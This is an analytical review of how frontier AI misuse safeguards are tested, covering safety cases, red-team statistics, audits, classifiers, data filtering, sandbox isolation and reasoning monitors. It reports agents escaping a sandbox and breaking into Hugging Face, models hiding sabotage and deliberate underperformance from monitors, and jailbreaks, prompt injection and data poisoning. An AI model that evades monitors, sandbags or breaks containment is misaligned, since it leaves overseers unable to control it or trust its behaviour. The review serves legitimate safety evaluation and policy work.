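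2. **Write a safeguards plan.** The plan lists system safeguards, which stop people who have access from getting harmful output, access safeguards, which keep dangerous people out, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the rest effective over time.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can include red-teaming of the whole system or of individual parts, tests on existing sets of harmful requests, and automated attacks by other AI systems. Outside organisations should either collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
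4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can defeat a safeguard that was good enough at release.
5. **Decide whether all this is sufficient.** The developer writes a justification, shows it to relevant third parties and ideally publishes a version, with redactions if necessary.

A developer that states its requirement before testing can't easily lower it after a bad result. But a requirement to "prevent" cyberattacks is too absolute to be useful, since no safeguard stops everyone. A better requirement might be that a person without training in biology cannot get a complete set of instructions for growing a dangerous virus within two weeks. The institute lets developers choose figures such as the two-week limit. It published a template to go with its paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, and expects to revise both as the field develops.

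Researchers, including three from the institute, later worked through the steps for a hypothetical company. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure how long people need to get past the safeguards, because a count of successful attacks says little about how much effort each one took. The company protects its model with refusal training, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks and daily updates to fix known weaknesses. It tests them as follows:

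1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know.
2. Red-teamers try to get answers to these requests. The company scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.
3. For each red-teamer, the company plots the number of requests answered against the time spent. It doesn't actually ban the red-teamers' accounts, because this would slow the test, but adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned them. A separate team works out how long it takes to get around a ban.
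4. The company combines these curves and estimates how much easier the protected model would make an attack.

Suppose, for example, that the unprotected model would save a novice 200 hours of work. If the red team needs 150 hours to get the same answers from the protected model, that model would still save the novice 50 hours. If the red team needs 300 hours, the novice would do better without the model. The company then estimates the risk from how many people would be willing to spend that much time and how likely they would be to succeed.

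The result depends on assumptions that Clymer and colleagues set out: the requests are representative, the red-teamers are more competent on average than the novices, the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the released product, and the model behaves the same way in testing and after release. If any of these is wrong, the company may underestimate the risk. The estimate also relies on expert judgement about how persistent attackers are, for which there is little direct data. It covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it would not justify a release if the main worry were a government weapons programme.

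The red team keeps working after release and tracks new jailbreaking methods, including those on black markets. Clymer and colleagues assume, as an arbitrary example, that the company needs a month to fix a problem. The company therefore has to forecast the risk a month ahead and act before the forecast risk exceeds the limit.

### What 300 failed attacks show

Testers often report safeguard results as a number of failed attacks. Suppose they make 300 independent attempts to get past a filter and none succeeds. If the true success rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)^300, which is 5% when *p* is about 1% and lower when *p* is higher. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately this bound.

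The true rate may be much lower than 1%, but this test cannot rule 1% out. At that rate, a million attempts by real users would produce about 10,000 successes. To lower the upper bound to one in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts without a success.

Even this bound is too optimistic against attackers who adapt, because their attempts are not independent. Suppose the testers used only ten methods, 30 times each, and that each method either always works or never does. They then have only ten independent results, and the upper bound on the share of methods that work is about 26%. Another 300 attempts with the same ten methods would not lower that bound.

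Real attackers also learn from each refusal and share what works. One of them may find what Clymer and colleagues call a universal jailbreak, a simple way to rewrite any question so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. If someone posts it online, the success rate of attacks could rise from close to zero the day before to close to 100% the day after for anyone who uses it.

A developer usually learns more by trying more varied attacks, and giving skilled testers longer to work on them, than by repeating the same attacks thousands of times. Repetition still helps measure random variation, since a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

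### Combining safeguards

Developers can respond to weak individual safeguards by using several at once. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence in depth, with safeguards in training, at release and in later monitoring. The combination adds less protection if the safeguards fail on the same attacks.

Suppose a model has three safeguards and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures are attacks that all three miss. These make up 5% of all attacks. The remaining failures overlap only by chance and add about 0.01%, so about 5% of attacks succeed, about 50 times as many as if the failures were independent.

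Testing three safeguards separately can show that each misses 10% of attacks, but not whether they miss the same ones. To find out, the developer has to run the same attacks against all three and record which safeguards fail together. If all three miss the same 5% of attacks, a fourth safeguard that catches 90% of those would reduce the total missed to about 0.5%, while one that also misses them would hardly help.

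Several AI safeguards could plausibly fail at once. A model trained to refuse harmful requests, a filter on requests and a filter on answers may all be trained on similar examples, so all three could miss a request written in an unusual code. The think tank IAPS, in its *Response to NIST RFI Feb 2024* (2024), urged the US standards agency to guard against "common cause failures" that defeat several layers at once. Safeguards that work in different ways, such as a filter and an identity check, are less likely to share a weakness, although an attacker using a trusted user's stolen account might get past both.

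OpenAI also says it uses several layers of defence to avoid depending too much on any one. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company concludes from a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that it should not rely on isolated test environments alone. It now also monitors its models in most settings and has its strongest models try to break out of the test environments. These escape attempts are a useful test of containment, but a model could share a blind spot with the engineers or models that designed the defences.

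### Safety cases

The UK's last step, a written justification, resembles a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain that a safety case uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for the conditions in which people will use it. It has four components:

- **Scope:** the model, its safeguards, who may use it and the conditions under which the argument holds.
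- **Objectives:** what "safe enough" means.
- **Arguments:** claims, divided into smaller claims, which together show that the system meets the objectives.
- **Evidence:** test results, expert reports and other support for each claim.

Unlike most process rules in AI law, a safety case has to be about the outcome. Even if a developer proves that it used state-of-the-art tests, in any sense of that phrase, it must also explain why passing them means that the risk is acceptable. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so a developer whose evidence is missing or unclear has failed to make its case.

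Safety cases became common after industrial accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not encourage companies to think about the safety of the whole system. Typically, the developer writes the case, an independent third party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides whether to go ahead.

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it has no dangerous abilities, so it could not cause a catastrophe even if someone wanted it to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this an inability safety case. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the safety case has to rest on the model's safeguards, so any weakness in the tests of those safeguards weakens the case.

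As an example of a safety objective, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Nobody could confirm by observation that a system meets this objective, since the rule of dividing three by the number of trials would require about 30 million years without such an event. The developer has to estimate the risk from models of how an attack might happen, and small errors in several estimates could multiply into a large one. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible, but hoped for a clear argument that would ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

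Parts of the Code come close to requiring a safety case. In its report to the AI Office, a signatory must justify in detail why a model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. However, the Code doesn't require a hierarchy of claims, which would make it easier for a reviewer to see which claim had failed.

Buhl and colleagues report that safety cases are recognised best practice in the UK and that most practitioners consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence that they work. Such evidence is hard to collect because serious accidents are rare. Critics in other industries have also complained that safety cases give false reassurance because they are difficult to write well and to review.

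### Criticism from safety engineers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) accepts that safety cases could help with frontier AI but argues that AI researchers have adopted the name without most of the method. In aviation or the nuclear industry, engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and keep it up to date until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly treated it as an argument about a finished model shortly before release.

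Feakins and colleagues compare AI safety with aircraft safety, which depends on careful engineering decisions throughout development as well as on testing. For a frontier model, those decisions might include which data to leave out of training, or whether to accept a design that makes the model more capable but its written reasoning harder to follow. By the time a developer tests the finished model, it may be too late or too expensive to change those decisions.

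Safety engineers also find errors in how AI researchers construct the argument. One published example cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. A company could produce hundreds of pages like this without testing its own reasoning. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

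The criticism is more justified for some papers than for others. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a hypothetical company keeps testing after release and has to respond when its estimate of the risk rises, but its safety case starts with a finished model and does not examine how the company trained it. Feakins and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the testing methods in this literature are rigorous and that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life cycle.

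AI developers can copy only so much from aircraft engineers, who usually understand how a design decision affects the strength of a wing. AI developers often cannot predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. A record of their decisions would show how much care they took and might help investigators after an accident, but developers would still need tests to show that those decisions had made the model safer.

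### OpenAI's proposal for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed using safety cases earlier, during training. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

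This partly answers the objection of Feakins and colleagues, because a developer could change or stop a run before it had a finished model. It also reflects a change in the risk. A model that uses tools during training can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it, so a safety case written just before release would come too late.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new abilities bring unexpected behaviour. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi was unsure whether OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thought it would be a large improvement if carried out in full.

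By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It described possible review by its Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a committee of its foundation's board. Internal review can stop a bad decision, but outsiders have more reason to trust a case that an independent reviewer has tried to refute. In a competitive market, a company's own reviewers may feel pressure to accept weak evidence so that training can continue.

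A shared standard would make it harder for a company to accept weak evidence just because its competitors did. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI saying international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027. If they largely define good evidence themselves, they will have the same conflict of interest as the companies whose shared opinion determines best practice under the Code.

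### Whether others can check the result

A safety case depends on its evidence, which outsiders often cannot examine. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "evidential inversion" because it reverses the pattern in most machine-learning research, where researchers face more pressure to release the material others need to check their results when those results are important. A routine image-recognition result may come with code and data, while a frontier AI developer's claim that a model cannot help to build a weapon may come with only a paragraph of summary.

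Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an index that gave major developers an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency in 2025 and found that none adequately disclosed how far its test data overlapped with its training data. They also discuss Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as an example of the most cooperative disclosure available. The company published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies evaluated the model. Independent researchers still could not reproduce the main safety claims, partly because Anthropic had redacted key sections.

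An attack success rate can mislead if readers don't know how it was measured. Suppose each try at an attack has an independent 1% chance of success. A team that counts every try separately will report a success rate of about 1%, while a team that allows 100 tries per harmful request and counts the request as a success if any try works will report about 63%. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research which found that such differences in measurement, rather than the quality of the attacks, often explain why one system appears safer than another.

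They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require an inventory from anyone who submits a paper with a frontier safety claim. Authors would list each claim, its scope, the material needed to check it and the main uncertainties. How strong a claim they could make would then depend on how much they disclosed:

- If authors can safely publish their prompts, code and scoring rules, they must do so and can make the claim at full strength.
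- If publication would create a serious risk, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the material, and the authors could make a strong but qualified claim.
- If even confidential review is impossible, they could mention the result as context but could not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate.

This seems a reasonable compromise between secrecy and openness, since a company with a good reason to withhold its test could do so but would have to claim less. A legislator could apply the same principle to safeguards by giving more weight to evidence that somebody else has been able to check. However, the conference can enforce the rule only for papers submitted to it, and developers make many of their safety claims in their own reports. Reproducibility also doesn't make a test relevant. If an outside team repeats the 300 attacks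 and they all fail again, the filter may still be weak against an attack that wasn't tested.

A more recent OpenAI proposal is similarly hard to verify. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set ability threshold. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. It has published figures for its own models, but they come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Its chief scientist acknowledged that different companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

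### How much an audit can assure

An auditor can check confidential evidence without making it public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation, whereas conclusions at lower levels are mostly limited to a particular system.

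AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. For the most advanced companies, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

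An auditor assessing a filter against biological misuse at AAL-1 might attack the filter and read the developer's test reports. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview staff and read internal records to check whether the filter was running on every product and whether the developer had left bad results out of its reports. Neither audit would prove that the filter could stop a skilled attacker. The assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditor checked, so an auditor working at a high level could conclude with great confidence that a safeguard is poor.

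Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. They also want audit findings to list their assumptions and to expire automatically when an important one no longer holds. A finding can become misleading within days or weeks, for example when the developer updates the model. A yearly audit like the one Illinois will require could therefore be out of date for much of the year unless new releases and serious incidents triggered extra reviews.

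Some of the proposal's more than 40 contributors work for organisations that assess or test AI systems, so they may benefit from greater demand for audits. The contributors recognise that the field needs many more auditors and that rapid growth could lower quality. They recommend an oversight body for auditors and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

### Evidence after release

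Field data can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release and suggests methods such as collecting user reports, paying people who find flaws, watching public forums for signs of misuse and analysing usage records while protecting privacy. Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than an existing safe model. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

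Monitoring how people use an AI system tells its developer more about frequent misuse, such as fraud, than about rare biological attacks. It also misses attacks that leave no trace in the developer's records, so a fall in recorded attempts could mean that attackers have given up or become better at hiding.

The table lists kinds of evidence, from the developer's own test to independent replication and field data. The later entries are not always stronger, since a demanding test by a skilled developer may reveal more than a few weeks of use without incident. A safety case has no row because a developer can build one from any of these kinds of evidence. None of the proposals requires a completed independent replication before release.

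| Evidence | What it can show | Proposals that ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | The safeguard withstood the attacks that the developer tried | EU Code, in every full assessment; UK principles, as one source of evidence |
| Outside test or review | The result does not depend only on the developer's skill and honesty | UK principles; EU Code, with exceptions; NeurIPS proposal, when publication would be dangerous |
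| Audit with confidential access | The company uses the safeguard as described and has reported its results fairly | *Frontier AI Auditing*: AAL-1 as a baseline, AAL-2 for leading developers |
| Independent replication | The result was not an error or a matter of luck | EU Code, as one way to show reproducibility; NeurIPS proposal, which requires the material that makes it possible |
| Field data | The safeguard works against real users, at least for attacks common enough to count | EU Code, through monitoring after release; Feakins and colleagues, as part of a safety case kept up to date until retirement |

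## How well present AI safety techniques are proven

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model in September, contains one of the largest recent sets of test results for AI safety techniques. It compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and includes findings from government and private testers. Training Astra to refuse harmful requests worked much better than it had for Sol, but monitoring its written reasoning worked less well.

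### Security of model weights

Besides using the access controls and encryption that the EU Code lists, a developer can limit how fast data leaves its network. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the network lets out no more than 10 megabits per second. A thief who got past every other control would still need more than 18 days to copy the weights, and the developer might notice the traffic in that time.

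Security controls have a long record in other industries, but developers publish little about how well they protect AI models. OpenAI lists access controls, restrictions on outgoing traffic, encryption of Astra's stored versions and monitoring for weight theft. It does not report whether anyone tried to steal the weights as a test, or how far they got. The company has a good reason for leaving this out, since a detailed result could help a real thief, but outsiders cannot tell which developers guard their models well.

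Developers also apply the controls unevenly. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, cites a study of how well AI companies had kept their voluntary commitments. The companies did worst on securing model weights and best on marking AI-generated content, although skilled attackers can remove the marks.

Weights can also leak through people who have permission to use them. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In a 2024 report, the research institute RAND listed 38 ways to attack weights and thought stopping the most capable states would require further research and help from governments.

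### Refusal training

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by having people or other models rate its answers, then training it to produce more of the highly rated ones. To strengthen this training, they use a program to write attack prompts designed to get harmful help, and train the model to refuse those too.

OpenAI switched off its filters to test this layer alone, using attacks that programs had written to defeat its earlier models. In the set on high-risk biology, Sol refused 5.8% of the attacks and Astra refused 97.3%. In the set on cyberattacks, Sol refused 59.0% and Astra refused 91.5%.

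The gap exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat models like Sol. However, half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had learned to resist more than one attacker's style. About one in 12 of the cyber prompts still got through, which is too many if refusal is the only defence. The training also made Astra slightly less likely to answer harmless biology questions. It answered 97.8% of them in another OpenAI test, compared with 98.9% for Sol.

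Models have also become better at resisting prompt injection through web pages and documents. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time against major models. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, later tested 1,810 of them on a version of Astra with safeguards. It estimated that an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The two studies used different attacks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. An agent that reads thousands of web pages gives attackers far more than 15 tries.

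Developers also train models not to take harmful shortcuts of their own, but the results depend heavily on who wrote the test. OpenAI gave agents very hard hacking exercises and planted a vulnerable service that they were not supposed to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra, the newer model, never did. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a simulation in which internet access seemed to be on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra did worse than Sol in later figures from the institute, at 29.2% against 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

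Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the institute's environment might be simulated, so Astra might behave differently in a real one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such awareness of being tested in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by Vishwarupe and colleagues, draws the same conclusion about the whole field: "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct".

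Refusal training is weakest in models whose weights anyone can download, because users can train the refusals away. Researchers have tried to make harmful knowledge harder to restore, but Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 100 training examples undid the effect. Users can also damage refusal training by accident. After researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

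### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

The filters on requests and answers are usually classifiers, programs that learn from examples to recognise harmful material. François and colleagues note that most closed models sold through an online interface come with some built-in protection of this kind.

Anthropic has published the most detailed series of tests, which covers its Constitutional Classifiers. Its researchers write a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, use a model to generate many examples of each, and train the classifiers on those examples. A classifier can stop an answer partway through if it becomes harmful.

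| Version | Test | Attack results | Harmless requests refused | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | Too many for practical use | High |
| Revised version, early 2025 | 10,000 generated attacks | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 23.7% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026 | About 1,700 hours of red-teaming | One high-risk weakness, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% | About 1% |

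The later versions need much less computing power because a light check screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The light check uses signals from inside the model, which the developer has already computed. The low rate of false refusals matters almost as much as the attack results, because a filter that blocked one harmless question in 20 would drive customers away and the developer would probably weaken it.

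Outside attackers have done better than the generated attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the revised version. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, and at least one used a universal jailbreak.

The AI Security Institute measures how long experts take to bypass a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. Seven hours would stop most casual users, but not a small group willing to spend a month. In early 2026, the institute's researchers built an automated attack that defeated Anthropic's classifiers. The attack needed a very large number of attempts,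 and a developer could detect many of them by watching for suspicious patterns across an account.

OpenAI combines a similar two-stage filter with refusal training. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the combination on Astra with its own questions. The protected model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. OpenAI's own biology test, which covered refusal training alone, gave a score of 99.8% for the most severe requests. The two tests used different questions, and SecureBio notes that some of the answers it counts as failures are much riskier than others. Even so, the two results would give a regulator very different impressions.

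Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see which layer had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's automated searches found new ones, which the company addressed. It expects that some universal jailbreaks will always exist and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

Classifiers can also fail when a user spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking conversations. The tests are also flawed, because a model sometimes answers a forbidden question with convincing nonsense. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research in which every output-based jailbreak monitor tested misjudged such answers, so some attacks reported as successful may have given the attacker nothing useful.

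### Filtering the training data

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This is one of the few techniques that could protect a model after people download it.

The strongest public test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and other organisations. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about those threats and about as well as the others on everything else. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose protections were added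 after training.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so an agent that can search the web may find much of what the developer removed. The test models were also far smaller than frontier models, which might work out missing facts from related science. No developer has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model.

According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering training data seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. It is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because legitimate customers value the same coding skills. The datasets are so large that developers cannot be sure they have removed everything harmful, and as few as 250 malicious documents can make a model misbehave when it sees a particular phrase. A developer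 that discovers a mistake after training may have to train the model again.

### Isolation of agents under test

Developers test a model's hacking ability in a sandbox with some of its safeguards switched off, so safety depends heavily on the sandbox's isolation. In July 2026, OpenAI's sandbox failed to contain the company's agents, and they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents worked in separate containers but got software from a shared internal service, which they also used to leave one another messages. From 8 July, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet, where they looked for material to help them solve the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its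 own network on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

OpenAI could not have patched a flaw that nobody knew about, but it had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Agents then overloaded the shared service, and investigators found on 5 July that it had been under unauthorised control. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents found another route the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A law that specified only the sandbox's software would not have fixed this, because someone also needed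 the authority and the information to stop the test.

The evidence about this failure is unusually good. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the independent findings came out on the same day as OpenAI's. The evidence also comes from real systems, and most AI safeguards lack evidence of that kind.

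However, it doesn't show how often a released product would do the same, because the agents ran without the usual instructions and safeguards. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to attack infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the settings used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also ran its review system on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These are the company's own results, produced afterwards. Even a rate 100 times lower can cause trouble when thousands of agents are running.

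The incident also did not depend on an exceptionally large model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to Sol, and Sol itself took part.

More capable models are harder to contain. OpenAI built 22 test targets from the kind of software that forms the first layer of its defences. When asked to break them, the model Sol broke one and Astra broke 10. OpenAI says it has stronger barriers behind this layer. But a test that cleared the layer for Sol would have been badly out of date for Astra. In August, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on Astra and paused many training and testing jobs until it could move them to compliant environments.

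### Monitoring written reasoning

One of OpenAI's monitors reads Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools inside the company, and a similar one covers most tool use by customers. It can pause a conversation if it detects serious misbehaviour, but it runs alongside the agent's work, so harm can occur before it reacts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

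One set of tests measured how much a monitor could learn from Astra's written reasoning when nobody had told Astra to hide anything. The monitor, a second model, read the reasoning and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task. The score is essentially the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that caught 90% of the cheating and cleared 80% of the honest work would score 0.72, while one that flagged everything would score zero.

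Astra scored lower than Sol in most comparisons, mainly because it wrote less. It sometimes wrote almost nothing, leaving the monitor little to read. When Astra wrote at length, its scores were much closer to Sol's, but in a few tests its reasoning still left out what had influenced its answer.

A monitor also becomes less trustworthy if the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI tested this with arbitrary instructions, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters throughout. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. The AI Security Institute found the same trend in its own test, with 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

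The institute also tested the models without written reasoning. It rated maths problems by how long they take a person to solve. Sol solved half of the problems that take 3.6 minutes, and Astra solved half of those that take 30.9 minutes. The Astra figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data. If it is roughly right, models can do much harder tasks than before without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read.

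OpenAI then told the models to hide things. In one test, Astra had to do ordinary programming in a copy of OpenAI's systems while secretly carrying out sabotage, such as disabling a monitor or moving protected weights. Monitors that read only the models' reasoning missed Astra's sabotage much more often than Sol's. A monitor designed for the test that also checked Astra's actions caught almost everything. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice did less well, and sometimes failed to give a case the top priority, which alerts the security team immediately.

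Deliberate underperformance was the hardest behaviour to catch. OpenAI told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and conceal that they were doing so. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. The first stage of OpenAI's regular monitor, which could see everything the model did, caught almost none of either model's. A wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model made it on purpose, so watching actions doesn't help much. If a law uses tests of what a model can do to trigger safeguards, a model that hid its abilities could avoid those safeguards.

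Some results were more encouraging. Astra could not secretly solve maths problems hard enough to need written reasoning, because a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. It also stresses that Astra evaded monitors mostly when told to do so. But in one experiment, where Astra was told to attack a planted target, simply mentioning that a monitor was reading its reasoning made it write less and lowered the detection rate.

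Nobody has fully explained the decline. Bengio and colleagues warn that giving a model feedback on its reasoning can teach it to conceal suspicious steps. OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant pressure of this kind, yet Astra's control over its reasoning increased during training. A rule against penalising suspicious reasoning would therefore be sensible but might not be enough to keep the method working.

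The AI Security Institute had too little time to test monitoring on long agent tasks and made no claim about how well monitoring works overall. It also found that the summaries of Astra's reasoning available to ordinary users were missing for up to 80% of some long simulated runs, so outside monitors relying on them would have missed most of the reasoning.

### Interpretability-based audits

OpenAI took the Astra results as a reason to develop audits that cover more than written reasoning. Interpretability researchers try to do this by reading the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They may train a simple detector to recognise the pattern that accompanies, say, deception, or use a second network to separate the activity into parts that people can label.

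Anthropic ran a blind test of such an audit in 2025. Its researchers trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not find it.

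The result supports giving auditors deep access more clearly than it supports interpretability, because the successful teams also searched the training data and studied the model's behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) better isolates the effect of each tool. It planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and gave an automated investigator different tools for finding them. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompted the model with varied questions. Some tools that worked well alone gave the investigator little help.

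In both experiments, researchers had planted the behaviours, so they knew the right answer. In a real model, an audit that finds nothing is as inconclusive as a failed red-team attack. Unplanned behaviour may also have a less distinct pattern than behaviour created for an experiment.

Interpretability has a more practical use in filters. OpenAI monitors patterns in Astra's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce harmful content, then pauses the answer for another check. The company must retrain these detectors for each model. They look for known kinds of harmful content, which is much easier than finding an unknown objective.

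### Mathematical guarantees

A proof can cover every case that fits its assumptions, including those nobody has tested. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, says such a guarantee would need a mathematical model of the world the AI system acts in, an exact statement of what counts as safe, and a method of checking that the system meets it.

Researchers have proved some properties of very small neural networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for tiny networks, similar in design to language models, that picked the largest number from a short list. Frontier models are many orders of magnitude larger. Bengio and colleagues do not discuss such proofs in their review of current safeguards.

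Specifying what to prove is probably harder than dealing with size. Nobody has an exact definition of "helping someone build a weapon", and the proof would also need an accurate description of what people might do with the answer. If either were wrong, the system could be dangerous even if the proof were valid.

Proofs are more realistic for the ordinary software around a model. Engineers have proved that seL4, a small operating-system core, does what its specification requires, and a developer could build a sandbox on software like this. But a proof covers only the part it describes. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service that supplied software packages, so a proof about the operating system alone would not have stopped them.

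### Use and proof compared

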